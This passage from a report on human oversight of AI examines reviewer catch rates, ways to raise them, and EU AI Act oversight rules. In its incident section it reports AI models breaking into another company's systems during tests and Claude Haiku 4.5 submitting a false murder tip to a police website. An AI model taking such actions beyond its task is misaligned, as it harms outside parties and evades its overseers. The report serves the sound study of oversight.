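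This 41% is a much looser measure than a catch rate, because Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have activated it, including a regulator or a court with the legal power to do so. Some of these people may not have known about the harm, and others knew but did nothing. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, so the classification is also uncertain.

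Perez describes a case, not involving AI, in which people didn't use an available stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A couple of them briefly tried to pull him free, so at least some saw that he was in trouble and were willing to help. Such cases are unusual. Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

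#### How incidents enter the record

The database collects things that went wrong, so it contains few errors that a reviewer caught in time. This can make oversight look much worse than it is. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 serious AI errors and stop 900 of them. If one in five of the 100 misses becomes a public incident, but only one in 100 of the successes does, the database will contain 20 misses and nine successes. The stop rate in the database will be 31%, although reviewers stopped 90% of the errors. Perez acknowledges this problem and notes that the database includes some near harms, but nobody knows how many.

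The records also omit errors that nobody discovers, which makes oversight look better than it is. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026). The search missed a fourth, from January, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all four might have gone unrecorded for longer.

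#### The false police tip

Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them almost 12 weeks later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

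The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam, so it never reached an investigator, but there is no sign that whoever or whatever marked it knew an AI system had sent it. A tally of outcomes would count this as a success for oversight, even though nobody stopped the model from submitting the form and the people responsible for the model took 81 days to alert the police.

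Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and says that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't easily check the assessment or look for cases Anthropic missed.

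## Trials of ways to make reviewers intervene

A remedy can get reviewers to look at more of an AI system's output, help them find problems in it, or make it easier for them to act. Researchers have mostly tested the first two kinds. Their trials measure what reviewers do, and none of those described here asked participants to predict how often they would catch a problem.

### Getting reviewers to look

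Airport baggage screeners have much the same problem as people who approve an AI agent's commands, because almost everything they check is harmless. People searching an image miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Many airports use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threat images more common and gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. The airport can also see what share of the inserted threats each screener catches.

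Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted items also help people find the real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched screens of 24 shapes for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. The researchers then mixed in extra screens that always contained a target, and pointed out the target afterwards. Students found 75.6% of the targets on the ordinary screens when the planted screens were included, and 68.0% when they were not. False alarms did not change significantly.

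The students did not search more thoroughly. Eye tracking showed that they inspected 16 or 17 shapes before correctly deciding that a screen had no target, with or without the planted screens. But they looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted target. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

The choice of planted errors therefore matters. In a larger experiment, some students saw planted screens with only one of the two targets. They got better at finding that target but not the other. Likewise, a law firm that plants invented court cases might teach its lawyers to catch invented cases but not real cases that the AI has misdescribed.

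The planting rate was also high, at a quarter of the screens. A final experiment suggests that planted items work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. Planting an error in one of every thousand outputs might do little to raise the catch rate, though it would still help to measure it.

Several simpler remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones after software showed them which areas they hadn't looked at, or made them wait before answering. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. These results are a reason to doubt that a compulsory pause before each approval would help much.

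Airports can safely show screeners fake threats during live work because there is no real gun in the bag, but a wrong insulin dose planted to test a reviewer could reach a patient. In a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes to test the people overseeing a system, but only in test environments. This is safer, but reviewers who know they are in a test will expect errors. Anthropic avoided this trade-off in its experiment with permission prompts by changing only the text on the screen. Companies could do the same in live work wherever they can separate what the reviewer sees from what the system does.

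#### Showing reviewers less

Reviewers might also read more carefully if they had less to read. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, such as the decline in refusals as Anthropic's testers worked through more prompts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes using conformal prediction to choose what people see. The AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set.

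This method can miss confident mistakes. With a 95% guarantee, up to about 50 in 1,000 answer sets will leave out the right answer. If such a set has only one answer, nobody reviews it, and if it has several, the reviewer has no correct answer to choose.

Any filter will let some errors bypass the reviewer, who must catch more of the rest to make up for it. If a filter removes 10% of the errors along with most of the harmless prompts, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, would need to catch just over 15% of the remaining ones to catch as many overall, while one who catches 80% would need to catch 89%. Filtering is therefore most promising where people hardly read the prompts.

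### Helping reviewers find the error

#### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI label appeared above each of 60 pictures. The label was wrong for ten of them, always those with the same 60:40 mix of cells. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who classified one of these ten correctly had overridden the AI.

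| Message about the AI | Catch rate without the message | Catch rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 71% | 87% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of its recommendations are correct | 71% | 80% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 70% | 83% |
| Experiment 3: same message as in experiment 2 | 65% | 68% |

Needless overrides hardly changed in any of the experiments. The two messages in experiment 1 gave the same information, but only the one about wrong recommendations produced a significant improvement, and only in the second half of the pictures. Their effects did not differ significantly, so the benefit of the negative wording is uncertain.

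The third experiment repeated the second with new participants and found almost no benefit. Pooling the two gives an average gain of about eight points, but the two results differ so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning protected people later, when they classified pictures without the AI. In the third experiment, warned participants then got 15% of the 60:40 pictures wrong, while unwarned participants got 24% wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

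Participants already knew that the AI was unreliable. In experiment 1, those who received no message estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, and the true figure was 17%. The pictures were also easy to judge. In experiment 3, people who worked without AI got only 4% of the 60:40 pictures wrong, so participants could have caught nearly all of the AI's errors by looking at the cells and ignoring the label.

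Participants' self-reports were fairly informative. People who accepted more of the wrong labels also said afterwards that they had followed the AI more, with a correlation of 0.58 in experiment 1. These reports were about overall reliance on the AI, so they don't show that people knew which answers they had got wrong.

#### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a decision before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by giving their own answer first. In an influential 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective versions. Later results have been mixed. In the face-matching experiments, people who decided first rejected more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373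 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on people reviewing the plans that AI systems present before carrying out a request. Plans may be a good place to intervene, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands. The 214 participants reviewed an AI plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

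Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than those who did neither exercise. Doing both didn't significantly help either. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected work needlessly. The paper's abstract says that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which could suggest that it clearly worked better than no exercise.

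An additional analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, makes the result harder to interpret. The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest accuracy in this analysis but the highest in the simple averages. The analysis also suggests that people judged faulty work more accurately than sound work, again the opposite of the averages. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this analysis.

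Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though the group that answered them accepted the most faulty work. An organisation that used staff ratings to choose between the exercises would probably have picked the worse one.

Programmers in the coding-agent experiment, who had both practice and feedback on their own failures, improved by about 24 points, more than participants in any of these trials.

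### Making it easier to act

An *if-then plan* ties an action to a specific cue. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled experiments on such plans and found that they help people achieve their goals. Nobody seems to have tested them with people who review AI output, for whom the choice of cue would matter. "If the AI makes a serious mistake, I will stop it" is a weak plan because the reviewer may never notice the mistake. "If a filing cites a case, I will open the case before I sign" is better because the reviewer can see a citation whether or not it is wrong, so the plan helps them look for mistakes as well as act on them.

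Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns against "pseudo-options" that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Removing such obstacles is necessary, but there is little evidence on how much it raises the catch rate where reviewers already have some authority. In Palermo, students were always free to refuse the experimenter's request, but far more refused after two other people in the room objected. A colleague who objects first may help more than a written rule that permits objections.

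Penalties for mistaken stops are easier to analyse. Let *m* be what a mistaken stop costs the reviewer, such as a reprimand, and *e* what a missed error costs them, after allowing for the chance that nobody traces it back to them. If *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, stopping is the cheaper choice for the reviewer when:

p > m ÷ (m + e)

If reviewers are penalized four times as heavily for a mistaken stop as for a missed error, they should stop the system only when they are more than 80% sure that something is wrong. If the penalties are equal, the threshold is 50%. With no penalty for mistaken stops, any doubt is enough. Removing that penalty should therefore raise both the catch rate and the number of needless overrides. An employer could still remove it, but should count the needless overrides and weigh them against the extra catches.

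These remedies would have made little difference in the coding-agent experiment, because the programmers fixed most of the defects they recognised. They are more useful where reviewers who reverse a decision would miss a target or contradict a supervisor.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even a reviewer who could catch more errors may have good reason not to try. A check pays for itself when:

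P(error) × P(catch, given check) × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a clerk reviews AI-written replies to customers. Two percent of the replies are wrong, the clerk finds half of the errors in the replies they check, and each check takes $1 of paid time. On average, a check prevents 1% of the loss an error would cause, so it is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $100. Checking for a wrongly promised refund that would cost the shop $500 saves $5 on average, while checking for a wrong opening time that would cost $20 in goodwill saves only 20 cents.

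A sensible clerk would therefore read only the replies about refunds. Suppose refunds account for ten of every 100 errors. The clerk catches five of those ten and none of the others, so the overall catch rate is 5%. But the 100 errors would have cost $6,800, and the clerk prevents $2,500 of that, or 37%. Checking every reply would have raised both percentages to 50% but taken much more time. A low catch rate can therefore be reasonable if the reviewer can tell in advance where the expensive errors will be.

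If the clerk needlessly overrides 5% of the good replies they check, and each override costs $4, the average check costs about 20 cents more and the break-even loss rises from $100 to about $120.

Some evidence suggests that the effort of checking affects whether people do it. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests making checks easier, for example by linking each citation to the passage it relies on. But effort can't easily explain why Vicente and Matute's participants accepted about three in ten wrong labels when a glance at the picture would have revealed the error. Perhaps even a glance didn't seem worthwhile when no patient could be harmed.

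Reviewers can also apply the rule correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else. Checking takes the reviewer's own time, while a patient or customer may bear most of the loss.

### What should follow from low catch rates

Some researchers want to make oversight a better job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues turned these preferences into 12 design considerations, but the workshops did not test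 whether following them raises the catch rate.

The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania showed that people can do well under good conditions, which is the case for better support, but even they followed more than half of the wrong "mandatory" labels. The warnings and planted targets raised catch rates by 3 to 16 percentage points, in simple tasks where people already caught around two thirds of the errors. Nobody knows whether they would help as much for someone whose catch rate starts at 14%.

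Others would let software do most of the checking and leave consequential decisions to people. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its testers refused, and software doesn't get tired. The cost rule also supports this arrangement. If an automated check removed 89% of the errors from the clerk's replies, the share of wrong replies would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. The break-even loss would rise from $100 to about $900, so the clerk would have reason to check only the most important replies.

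However, someone has to decide in advance which decisions are consequential, and if they miss one, no person will check it. The software must also recognise the error, and a classifier built to block destructive commands would miss many silent defects. AESIA, by contrast, generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. That would give people the chance to stop every error, but it would also make alert fatigue more likely.

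In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and obtain democratic approval. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports the worry behind this proposal, that a human reviewer may serve mainly to legitimise a flawed system. The paper also supports Green by noting the irony that organisations often introduce AI because they expect it to decide better than people do, then ask those people to catch its mistakes.

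A critic could reply that a low catch rate doesn't by itself justify keeping a system out of use. Suppose officials working alone make the wrong decision in 10% of cases, while an AI system is wrong in 5% and its reviewers catch 30% of those errors. If the reviewers never override a correct decision, 3.5% of final decisions are wrong, so refusing to deploy the system would nearly triple the number of mistakes. But most of the improvement here comes from the AI's accuracy. An agency could openly justify the system on that basis, consistent with Green's demand for a justification, without presenting the reviewers as the main protection. Green's proposal is stronger when the AI's errors are worse than the ones it replaces, or when the agency can't show how accurate the AI is.

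A second, practical objection is that results from one group of reviewers may not apply to another, and an update to the AI could change which errors it makes. An agency that retested oversight after every update could spend a lot of money and still have out-of-date results. It could limit the cost by retesting only after major changes and using planted errors to monitor reviewers in between.

### What Article 14 requires

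The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems without saying how many errors it must catch. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
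- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The article's only numerical requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64%, but they catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

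These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure a catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch reviewers at work and test whether they detect errors and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor using it can approve oversight that doesn't work. The test provides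 direct evidence, but it requires experts in human behaviour, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear.

The two methods could give very different results for the requirement on automation bias. A company could satisfy a checklist item on awareness by training its reviewers about the bias. But in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning barely changed how many of the AI's wrong labels participants accepted. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, says that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias.

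European standards may eventually determine whether companies have to measure oversight. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and the one on human oversight was still in development. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, companies could present almost any form of oversight as compliant.
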